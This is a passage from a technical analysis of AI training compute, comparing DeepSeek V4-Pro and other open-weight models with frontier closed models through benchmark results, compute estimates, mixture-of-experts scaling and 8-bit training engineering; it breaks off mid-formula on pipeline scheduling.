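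The choice of domain weights therefore matters a lot. Cyber and abstract reasoning have only one of the nine tests each, so if the domains were weighted equally, those two tests would supply about two-fifths of V4-Pro's estimate, and they are two of its worst results. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only a subset of the cyber challenges and used the fitted model to estimate its full score of 32%. The published margin of error on the overall estimate, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of domains and weights. A suite with more mathematics and science would have put V4-Pro closer to the frontier.

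V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and by 34 on PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have prepared for. The larger gap on PortBench could mean that V4-Pro's public scores overstate its ability, but it gives no reason to single out DeepSeek, because GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, has almost the same scores as V4-Pro on both tests. Either OpenAI and DeepSeek both tuned their models to the public test, or PortBench is better at separating very strong coding models from good ones.

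CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, which is a reason to check its methods. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. But it limited how many tokens a model could use in the coding and cyber tests, which may have put V4-Pro at a disadvantage because the model is unusually wordy. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted 190 million output tokens from V4-Pro in one run of its tests, among the highest totals it had measured (*DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026). A limit could cut such a model off before it finishes, although CAISI doesn't report how often that happened.

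The lag is the time between the releases of models with similar ability. CAISI found that V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GPT-5's ability is also near 800, the best public models gained about 460 points in those eight months, and their odds of solving a given task tripled every three and a half months. At half that pace, the same difference in ability would have meant a lag of 16 months.

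DeepSeek's estimate of a three- to six-month lag is shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months at least partly because DeepSeek's is based on reasoning benchmarks, while CAISI's covers five domains. V4-Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, then roughly two months old, on science and mathematics, but well behind it on abstract reasoning and the cyber and coding tasks. CAISI's figure is more useful for questions about law or safety because it covers hacking and long software tasks and relies partly on tests that DeepSeek could not have trained for.

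### Scores since April

Artificial Analysis combines about nine tests into its Intelligence Index. It revises the tests often, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

| Date (2026) | Index version | Open-weight model | Score | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
| April | 4 | DeepSeek V4-Pro preview | 52 | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
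| April | 4 | DeepSeek V4-Flash preview | 47 | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
| August | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October | 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| October | 5 | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models within three to six points of the leading closed ones. The August rows come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* and from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) of a small update, which raised scores slightly. V4 Flash 0731 came within 13 points of the best model. It is an update of V4-Flash, whose pretraining took about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP.

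In the October version, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although it scored 46 before Moonshot had released its weights, and its training compute is uncertain. Among models whose weights were already public, the best score was 32, which is 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that this is also below the 36 scored by Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

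Private questions are only part of the explanation, because the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks. On one of its private tests, FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, although Gemini leads by 18 points on the whole index. The test consists of 132 coding tasks from open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and a single serious fault brings the mark to zero.

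V4.1 Flash was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its token count and active parameter count would settle the question, but its total parameter count also helps. The model has 552 billion parameters, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). If DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as it did V4-Pro, the model would need about 50 billion active parameters, or 9% of the total, to reach 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro activates 3% of its parameters and V4-Flash about 5%. Much more training data or a very large amount of reinforcement learning could still put V4.1 Flash above 10^25 FLOP.

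Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that DeepSeek also updated V4-Pro in August and then published the new weights. The smaller V4.1 Flash overtook the updated model on the index within a month. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* gives the updated V4-Pro a score of 23, probably on version 5 of the index, since the weaker V4 Flash scored 50 on version 4.1. If so, the updated V4-Pro is 35 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

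These comparisons use only public models, so they understate how far models trained with under 10^25 FLOP lag behind the best models the leading laboratories have built. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's internal index, Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scores 179.4, while a model available only inside the company in November scores 186.3.

### Usefulness in work

V4-Pro does better on tests of practical work than on the October index. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs a benchmark of office work called the Tuesday Work Index. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches 59.7 on the Tuesday Work Index* gives the April preview 49.1 points and the later release 59.7, compared with 66.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 66.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. V4-Pro scored 42.1% on following complicated professional instructions, and the leader scored 50.5%. V4-Pro is level with the leading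 models on the school and university competition problems in CAISI's suite, but on research mathematics it solved 38.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74.4%.

V4-Pro's low price partly makes up for this. Surge AI paid about $11 to run the research mathematics test on V4-Pro and about $172 on GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, Artificial Analysis paid $1,071 to run its index on V4-Pro and $4,811 on Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a similar price, and V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. A business may well find V4-Pro more useful than a frontier model if V4-Pro can do the tasks it needs.

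The April version of V4-Pro also rarely declines to answer factual questions that it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis found that it answered 94% of them anyway, a weakness that barely shows in tests that reward only correct answers. In legal or medical work, someone would have to check almost everything it stated as fact.

### How much compute the rivals used

Closed developers seldom publish training compute, so comparisons with them relied on guesswork until December 2026, when Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

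The disclosure gives upper limits for most of the models but no exact figures. The total appears to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on Twitter that the total covers post-training. 机器之心 describes it more narrowly, as the compute of a single training run, and lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the other things that need large amounts of compute. The clarification is the better evidence on reinforcement learning because it addressed that question directly. The total almost certainly excludes experiments.

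It is less clear how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A Claude model trained on private synthetic text could be under 10^26 FLOP by Anthropic's count and over it by the European Commission's. The figure also need not include the compute used to train a larger teacher model. If Anthropic trained some of its cheaper models partly on the outputs of an expensive one, another company could not reproduce them with the stated compute alone.

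The excluded work could be very large. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, at 40% utilisation, takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that costs $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but a final training run of this size is clearly a small part of Anthropic's costs.

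Outside estimates had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His figures were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

In a reply to backslashN, Nesov cut his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute estimate fell by a factor of four because a smaller model also needs less text. He chose the new values to fit the disclosure and Anthropic's profit margins, so they are a plausible explanation of those figures but don't independently confirm them.

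He thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. His working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26. Earlier, *my picture of the present in ai* guessed that Mythos had about 800 billion active parameters, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic was expected to use. At 60 tokens per parameter, that is 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is in the same range. Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for the next large model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed. David Sacks's figure of 10^27 for today's leading models may therefore fit the next generation better.

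### The ratio to explain

By these figures, Claude Opus 4.6 probably took about seven times as much compute as V4-Pro, and less than ten times if Nesov is right about which models are under the limit. V4-Pro does not fully make up for that difference. Opus 4.6 leads it by 199 points in CAISI's scores, which triples the odds of success on a given task. Fable 5 may have taken about 30 times as much compute as V4-Pro, and its lead is larger. The training runs give little support to the much-quoted claim that American models cost a hundred times as much to train as cheap Chinese ones.

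Even a factor of seven may overstate DeepSeek's advantage, because it comes from comparing V4-Pro with a better model. A fairer comparison would be with the model of equal ability that took the least training compute. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, inexpensive model by OpenAI's standards, scored 749 on CAISI's scale, with a margin of error that overlaps V4-Pro's. OpenAI has not said how much compute it took to train. If it took about 10^25 FLOP, excluding the compute for any larger model used to train it, DeepSeek has no advantage at that level of ability. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see their training data.

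The best-supported compute ratio is still from 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B with about a twelfth of its training compute. Both models' compute figures rest on published details, and the models came out only five months apart. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that models trained with close to 10^25 FLOP partly make up for a compute disadvantage of somewhat less than tenfold, but only several months after the larger models are released.

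## Mixture of experts: more parameters without more operations

Ten of the twelve models in the earlier table of training compute are mixtures of experts, including every one released in 2025 or 2026. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, outscored Llama 3.1-405B with about a twelfth of the compute. Llama 3.1-405B is dense, so the architecture is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

### How a token reaches its experts

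A large language model is a stack of layers that update a long list of numbers representing each token. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, made of a few large matrix multiplications, processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

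The last 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers work this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight.

Let *u* be the token's list of 7,168 numbers when it arrives at the experts. Each routed expert *i* has a list of the same length, cᵢ, which it acquires in training. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products (written u·cᵢ) and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

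sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·cᵢ))

The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 248. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one:

gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the eight selected scores)

The output is the original list, plus the shared expert's output, plus the weighted sum of the eight selected experts' outputs:

h = u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ Fᵢ(u)

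Here Fᵢ(u) is what expert *i* produces from *u*. Suppose a layer had four routed experts, A to D, and each token used two. If the scores were 0.90, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20, the router would choose A and B and give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. C and D would not run on that token, even though C's score was almost as high as B's.

The router and the experts learn together how to divide the work, and the division need not match human subjects such as law or chemistry. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for nearly every token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it separately.

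### Operations follow active parameters

Each of V3's experts consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters in total. Across all layers, the experts contain most of the model's 671 billion parameters.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 654 | 20 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Everything else | about 14 | about 14 |
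| Total | 671 | 37 |

The routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters but only a little over half of the parameters used for each token. If DeepSeek had doubled the number of routed experts to 512 and still used eight per token, the model would have had about 1.3 trillion parameters. The extra work per token would have been computing 256 more router scores in each layer, which is equivalent to adding about 0.1 billion active parameters and would have raised training compute by less than half a percent.

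A model stores what it learns in its parameters, so more parameters let it store more. Different tokens use different experts, so all 256 in a layer learn something over a whole training run. On average, each routed expert processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens. But each token uses only 37 billion parameters, so there is no reason to expect V3 to match a dense model with 671 billion. Its equivalent dense size should be somewhere between the two numbers, and only experiments can show where.

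### Keeping the experts busy

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. If one expert starts out slightly better than the others, the router sends it more tokens, so it gets more training, improves further, and receives still more tokens. The other experts learn little and their parameters are wasted, a problem known as routing collapse. Uneven routing also wastes chip time, because developers spread the experts over many chips, and the chips whose experts receive few tokens have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

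The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven routing added to the prediction error that training tries to reduce. If the penalty is too large, the router learns to send tokens to unsuitable experts to balance the load, and the model's predictions get worse.

DeepSeek-V3 mostly relies on a simpler correction. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, and the router picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. For most of the run, a step covered about 63 million tokens, so an even split would send about two million to each expert.

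The bias affects only which experts the router selects. The weights gᵢ still come from the original scores. In the four-expert example, suppose B is overloaded for 30 steps in a row and its bias falls to −0.03. Its adjusted score is then 0.57, just below C's 0.58, so the router sends the token to A and C. Their weights are 0.61 and 0.39, computed from their original scores of 0.90 and 0.58. The bias moves a token away from B only when the next-best expert scores nearly as high.

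DeepSeek froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of training. It also kept a very small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. DeepSeek reports that the bias method worked better than balancing by auxiliary loss alone, and that it kept the load even enough to process every token, whereas some earlier systems skipped tokens when an expert was full.

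The method sometimes needs changes to work well. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) used it for a large set of test models but had to modify it to keep training stable. Among other changes, they added some randomness to the selection so that experts just below the cut-off would occasionally get a token.

### How much compute it saves

The natural measure of the benefit is a compute multiplier, which is the FLOP a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the FLOP a mixture of experts needs to reach the same loss. The most direct measurements come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which a team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The team first found good training settings for each compute budget, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts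 models, so that poor tuning would not put either kind at a disadvantage.

The central experiment held the work per token constant and varied the number of experts in each layer from 2 to 256, so the share of experts active for each token ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the model with the smallest active share had the lowest loss. The multiplier grew with the budget. Splitting the experts into smaller ones helped up to a point and then hurt, and that point came sooner when routing was uneven.

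Tian and colleagues used these results to predict a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. They then trained such a model, with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took about seven times as much compute. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

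The average hides some large differences. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and the sparse one 35.7. On HumanEval-Plus, a strict coding test, the sparse model led by 51.8 to 35.4. The sparse model was also slightly ahead on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and it won on a test of multi-step logic and on competition mathematics, so the results do not fit a simple pattern of sparse models being better at knowledge and worse at reasoning. Some of these gaps may be chance, since there was only one model of each kind, but equal loss does not guarantee equal ability at a particular task.

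Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports how sparsity, the total number of experts divided by the number active, affects the compute needed to reach a given loss. In runs of roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, Moonshot varied the total number of experts while keeping eight active and one shared. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32.

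Each doubling of the number of experts therefore cut compute by a factor of about 1.2, both from sparsity 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32. The step from 32 to 48 saved at least as much in proportion to its size, so the returns were not yet falling. But each doubling also nearly doubles the parameters the developer has to store. Moonshot also tested a sparsity of 64 but settled on 48, with 384 experts, because higher sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. V3's sparsity is 32, so K2's extra experts should have saved Moonshot only about 13% of its compute.

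Sarkar and colleagues also found that sparser models performed better for a fixed number of FLOP, in models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. That result depends on letting the total size grow. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which is based on 446 controlled experiments, derives the best share of parameters to activate for a given total size, and that share shrinks as the total grows. Activating too few parameters therefore wastes capacity when memory limits the total, but when only FLOP are limited, a model can gain inactive parameters without using more FLOP, so there is almost always a reason to add them.

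Google's released Gemma 4 models include both dense and mixture-of-experts designs (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Raschka compares the two largest in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active, and scores slightly below the 31-billion-parameter dense model while using about an eighth of the operations per token. This is consistent with a multiplier somewhat below 8 if both models had similar data and training, but it isn't a controlled experiment.

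### From 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP

Any estimate of how much compute DeepSeek-V3 saved by being sparse is an extrapolation, because no one has published a controlled comparison of dense and sparse models anywhere near 10^24 FLOP. V3 took about 11,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in Tian and colleagues' architecture experiments, and about 650 times as much as the sparse model they trained as a test. A dense model that matched V3 would take perhaps five or ten times as much compute to train, and a developer with that much compute would rather train a better model.

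Tian and colleagues' formula makes the multiplier depend on three things: the active share of the experts *A*, the compute *C*, and the granularity *G*, which is twice the length of a token's list divided by the width of an expert. With their fitted values it is approximately

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^−p

p = 0.0761 log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂G − 0.0167 (log₂G)²

Base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for granularity reproduce the published prediction and the best expert size. V3 uses 9 of its 257 experts, so *A* is 3.5%. Its granularity is 7. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives a multiplier of about 12. More than half of that comes from assuming that the multiplier keeps growing with compute beyond 3 × 10^20 FLOP, where the experiments ended. If the growth stopped there, the multiplier would be a little under 5.

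Sarkar and colleagues fitted the loss itself. In their formula, *N* is the total number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, *r* the active share of the parameters, and *G* the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of an expert:

loss = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/r^0.125 + 0.712/(r^0.557 N^0.170 G^0.951) + 0.313

The third term is a sparsity penalty that doesn't shrink as the model grows. It is 0.26 for V3 and 0.18 for a dense model of any size. The formula implies that a dense model would need about 170 billion parameters, 4.6 times V3's active parameters, to match V3 on the same text.

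| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from Tian and colleagues' formula | Multiplier from Sarkar and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' test model | 5 × 10^21 | 6.5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 | 4.6 |

Both formulas come close to the roughly sevenfold saving in the one direct test, but they disagree by a factor of more than two about V3. The advantage of sparsity grows with scale in one formula and shrinks in the other. Neither estimate for V3 deserves much confidence. Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine most of the coefficients only in combination. The least sparse models in their reported range are already half inactive, so the comparison with a dense model is also an extrapolation.

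Tian and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by Clark and co-workers, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones faded beyond a certain size. They attribute this to training every model on the same amount of text, which leaves large sparse models undertrained, because a mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense model. That is a good objection to the 2022 result, but it doesn't show that the advantage grows indefinitely. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, the multiplier would be about the same at every scale.

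A reasonable estimate is that sparsity reduced V3's training compute by a factor of 5 to 12. Sparsity could therefore explain V3's whole advantage over Llama 3.1-405B, or leave a factor of about 2.5 to be explained by everything else. The comparison also makes DeepSeek look better because Meta had chosen a dense architecture, which needs more compute. The same ratio would be much more impressive against another sparse model.

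### What sparsity costs

A mixture of experts saves operations but not memory. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so they don't fit on a server with eight H800 chips, which has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do the same number of operations per token and fit on a single chip. Training takes far more memory, because DeepSeek also keeps a high-precision copy of each parameter, the latest correction to it and two running averages of past corrections. At 12 bytes per parameter, these come to about 8 terabytes, the memory of a hundred H800s.

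The experts are on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data. During V3's training, each layer's routed experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers. In every layer, the software sent each token's list of numbers to the chips with its chosen experts and then collected the results. In the forward pass alone, this can move about 5 megabytes between servers for a single token. The links between servers are less than a third as fast as those inside one, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. Communication still took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek redesigned its training schedule to do both at once.

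Communication limits how sparse a large model can usefully be, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes, citing other developers' reports. Sarkar and colleagues measured the operations and transfers on Nvidia B200 chips and used the results to estimate how long whole designs would take. On 512 chips, they estimated that the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse. Splitting the experts into smaller ones raised this to up to 2.66 times, partly because chips are inefficient at many small matrix multiplications.

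The sparsest model was the best for a fixed number of FLOP, but not for a fixed number of chips and days. With 32 chips running for five days, the estimated loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity. Sarkar and colleagues then trained several designs with up to 250 billion parameters and confirmed that they rank differently at equal FLOP than at equal hardware time.

Serving the model to users is harder too. For the stage that writes answers, DeepSeek's smallest deployment unit for V3 has 320 chips. Each chip holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the chips are reserved for the shared expert and copies of heavily used experts. DeepSeek updates the choice of copies periodically, for example every ten minutes, based on demand. Such a system is efficient only with heavy traffic. Each expert processes one token in 32, so giving every expert a batch of 256 tokens takes about 8,000 tokens from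 different conversations. Someone with a few users can run the model on far fewer chips, but loading weights from memory then cancels much of the saving in operations.

A count of training FLOP doesn't include the extra time and memory that more experts require. A company that pays for chips by the hour will stop adding experts when the extra time and memory outweigh the lower loss. A company with plenty of chips and a legal limit on FLOP would have a reason to add more. Developers have been adding experts even without such a limit, from 256 routed experts in V3 to 384 in K2 and 896 in Kimi K3.

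### Llama 4

Sparsity alone is not enough to make a model trained with little compute competitive. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick are both sparse, and each took less than half of 10^25 FLOP to train, but they did not do well.

Scout took a quarter more compute to train than V3, but by Meta's own figures it scored slightly lower than V3 on academic subjects and graduate-level science. This may be because Scout has only 16 routed experts per layer and 109 billion parameters in total, a sixth as many as V3.

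Maverick's results are harder to explain. By Meta's figures, it beat the original V3 on both of those tests, by about 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 11 on GPQA-Diamond, using about two-thirds of the compute. It did worse in tests run by others. On the Aider polyglot benchmark, 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, Maverick solved about 16% and the original V3 about 48%. On LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, an experimental version tuned for conversation had reached second place, but the version Meta released came 32nd.

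Maverick's experts may partly explain its weaker results. Each token uses one shared expert and only one of 128 large routed experts, and only every second layer has experts. By Tian and colleagues' formula, experts this coarse are less efficient than V3's finer ones by a factor of about 1.7. That inefficiency and the smaller amount of compute could make Maverick somewhat worse than V3 on everything, but they don't easily explain why it is ahead on science questions and so far behind on code. Differences in training data and post-training are a more likely cause, although Meta hasn't published enough to show which mattered most.

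Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 make a cleaner comparison, because Moonshot closely copied V3's design when it built K2. Both have 61 layers and experts of the same size, and their pretraining compute is almost equal. By Moonshot's measurements, K2's greater sparsity reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.15. Yet Kimi Team report that K2 outscored DeepSeek's improved V3 of March 2025 by 65.8% to 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by 75.1% to 68.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Most of that gain must come from something other than the number of experts, such as K2's different training algorithm, its data or its post-training.

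### Closed models are sparse too

At least some of the leading closed models use the same design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model, then Google's most advanced, as a sparse mixture of experts, and gives the usual reason, that the design separates a model's total capacity from the computation needed to process each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that document for the newer model's architecture. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell marginally short of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model in DeepSeek's own reasoning tests, so the comparison with Gemini was between two sparse models.

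Google doesn't publish the number of experts or the share of parameters that are active, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less about their main models. Nvidia slides describe a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people take this to be GPT-4, but OpenAI has not confirmed that. The richest laboratories probably do use mixture of experts, since it cuts training compute several-fold and Google researchers helped to develop it.

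Chinese developers could still gain something by using sparser models than their rivals. Suppose a closed model has a sparsity of 8 and an open-weight one has 48. In Moonshot's experiments, that difference reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.69. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a factor of roughly 2 at the same scale, and somewhat more at larger scales if the advantage grows with compute. Claude Opus 4.6 probably took about seven times as much compute as V4-Pro. If Opus 4.6 is also sparse, a similar difference in sparsity would account for a factor of about two, and any remaining efficiency advantage for V4-Pro would have to come from engineering, data or learning from stronger models.

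## Engineering that makes operations cheaper and engineering that makes fewer of them enough

Developers call training efficient for two different reasons. Each operation may take less time or money, for example because the chips multiply 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Or the model may reach a given ability with fewer operations, for example because a better algorithm adjusts its parameters. A company that is short of chips or money benefits from both. Every operation counts equally toward a cap on FLOP, so a company at the cap benefits directly only from using fewer operations.

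DeepSeek-V3 has a reputation both for lowering the cost of each training operation and for needing fewer operations. DeepSeek and Meta published enough about V3 and Llama 3.1-405B to show which of these made V3 so much cheaper to train than Llama.

### V3 and Llama 3.1-405B by the chip-hour

Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for training Llama 3.1-405B. The table sets this against V3's pretraining.

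| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours (millions) | 2.664 | 30.84 | 11.6 |
| Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | 3.3 | 38 | 11.5 |
| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's H800 chips did about as much work per hour as Meta's H100s, so V3's saving came almost entirely from doing fewer operations. The two chips are comparable. According to a SemiAnalysis analysis cited in Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the H800 has the H100's full computing speed, and only the links between chips are slower.

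A more careful count changes the comparison little. Including attention adds about 13% to V3's operations and about 4% to Llama's, which puts DeepSeek's chips about 8% ahead of Meta's. Meta's chip-hours may also cover more than pretraining, but V3's chip-hours for all stages are only 5% higher than for pretraining alone.

Both rates are about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives a higher figure, 380 to 430 trillion, for the time training was running. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and in one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. V3's cluster had 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

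Matching Meta's rate was still hard, because a dense model is easier to run. Llama's chips didn't have to send tokens to experts on other servers, and Meta says it chose a dense design to keep training stable. Unlike Meta, DeepSeek had the advantage of doing most of its multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia says doubles the H100's peak speed to 1,979 trillion operations per second. If V3 had used its chips as fully as Llama did, it would have done nearly twice as much work per hour. Sparsity apparently cancelled most of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. Without 8-bit arithmetic and the other engineering, V3 would still have needed fewer operations than Llama, but idle chips would have wasted much of the saving.

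### Training with 8-bit numbers

A computer stores a fractional number in binary scientific notation, as a sign, an exponent and a few digits. The 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for V3 has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, so it can represent only eight values between one power of two and the next. Between 16 and 32 these are 16, 18, 20 and so on, and the chip has to round 17.1 to 18. In return, multiplication is faster than with 16-bit numbers, and each number takes half as much memory and half as long to send.

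The format also has a narrow range. Its largest number is 448, and anything smaller than about 0.001 rounds to zero. Training software therefore multiplies each set of numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest one just fit. If one number is very large, the factor has to be small, which pushes many ordinary numbers close to zero, where they lose most of their precision. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 numbers in a token's list and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own group or block.

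Errors also build up in sums. Each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and for 8-bit numbers the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%, so its software moves the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

The parameters need more precision during training because most corrections are tiny. The next 8-bit number after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.001 to 1 leaves it at 1, no matter how many times the step is repeated. DeepSeek kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, in which a thousand such corrections would turn 1 into 2, and rounded the values to 8 bits for the multiplications. It also kept the router, attention and the input and output stages at higher precision.

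DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, a difference DeepSeek attributes to ordinary randomness. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so even if 8-bit training were worse by the full 0.25%, that would be equivalent to losing only about 5% of the compute. A company limited by chip costs would gladly accept that for a much faster run, but a company at a FLOP cap would get no extra operations in return.

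### Hiding the communication

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 consecutive stages and put each stage on different chips. Each small batch of text passes through the stages in order, and the corrections come back in the opposite order. The last stage is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first stage waits for corrections to return. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

Let *P* be the number of stages, and let *F* and *B* be the times that one stage needs for a forward and a backward pass. In a standard schedule, each chip is idle during every training step for

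(P − 1)(F + B)

An earlier improvement takes advantage of the fact that the backward pass consists of two calculations. The previous stage is waiting for one of them, but nothing is waiting for the corrections to the stage's own parameters. The chip can save those corrections, which take time *W*, for moments when it would otherwise be idle. The bubble shrinks to

(P − 1)(F + B − 2W)

DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline. Its bubble is

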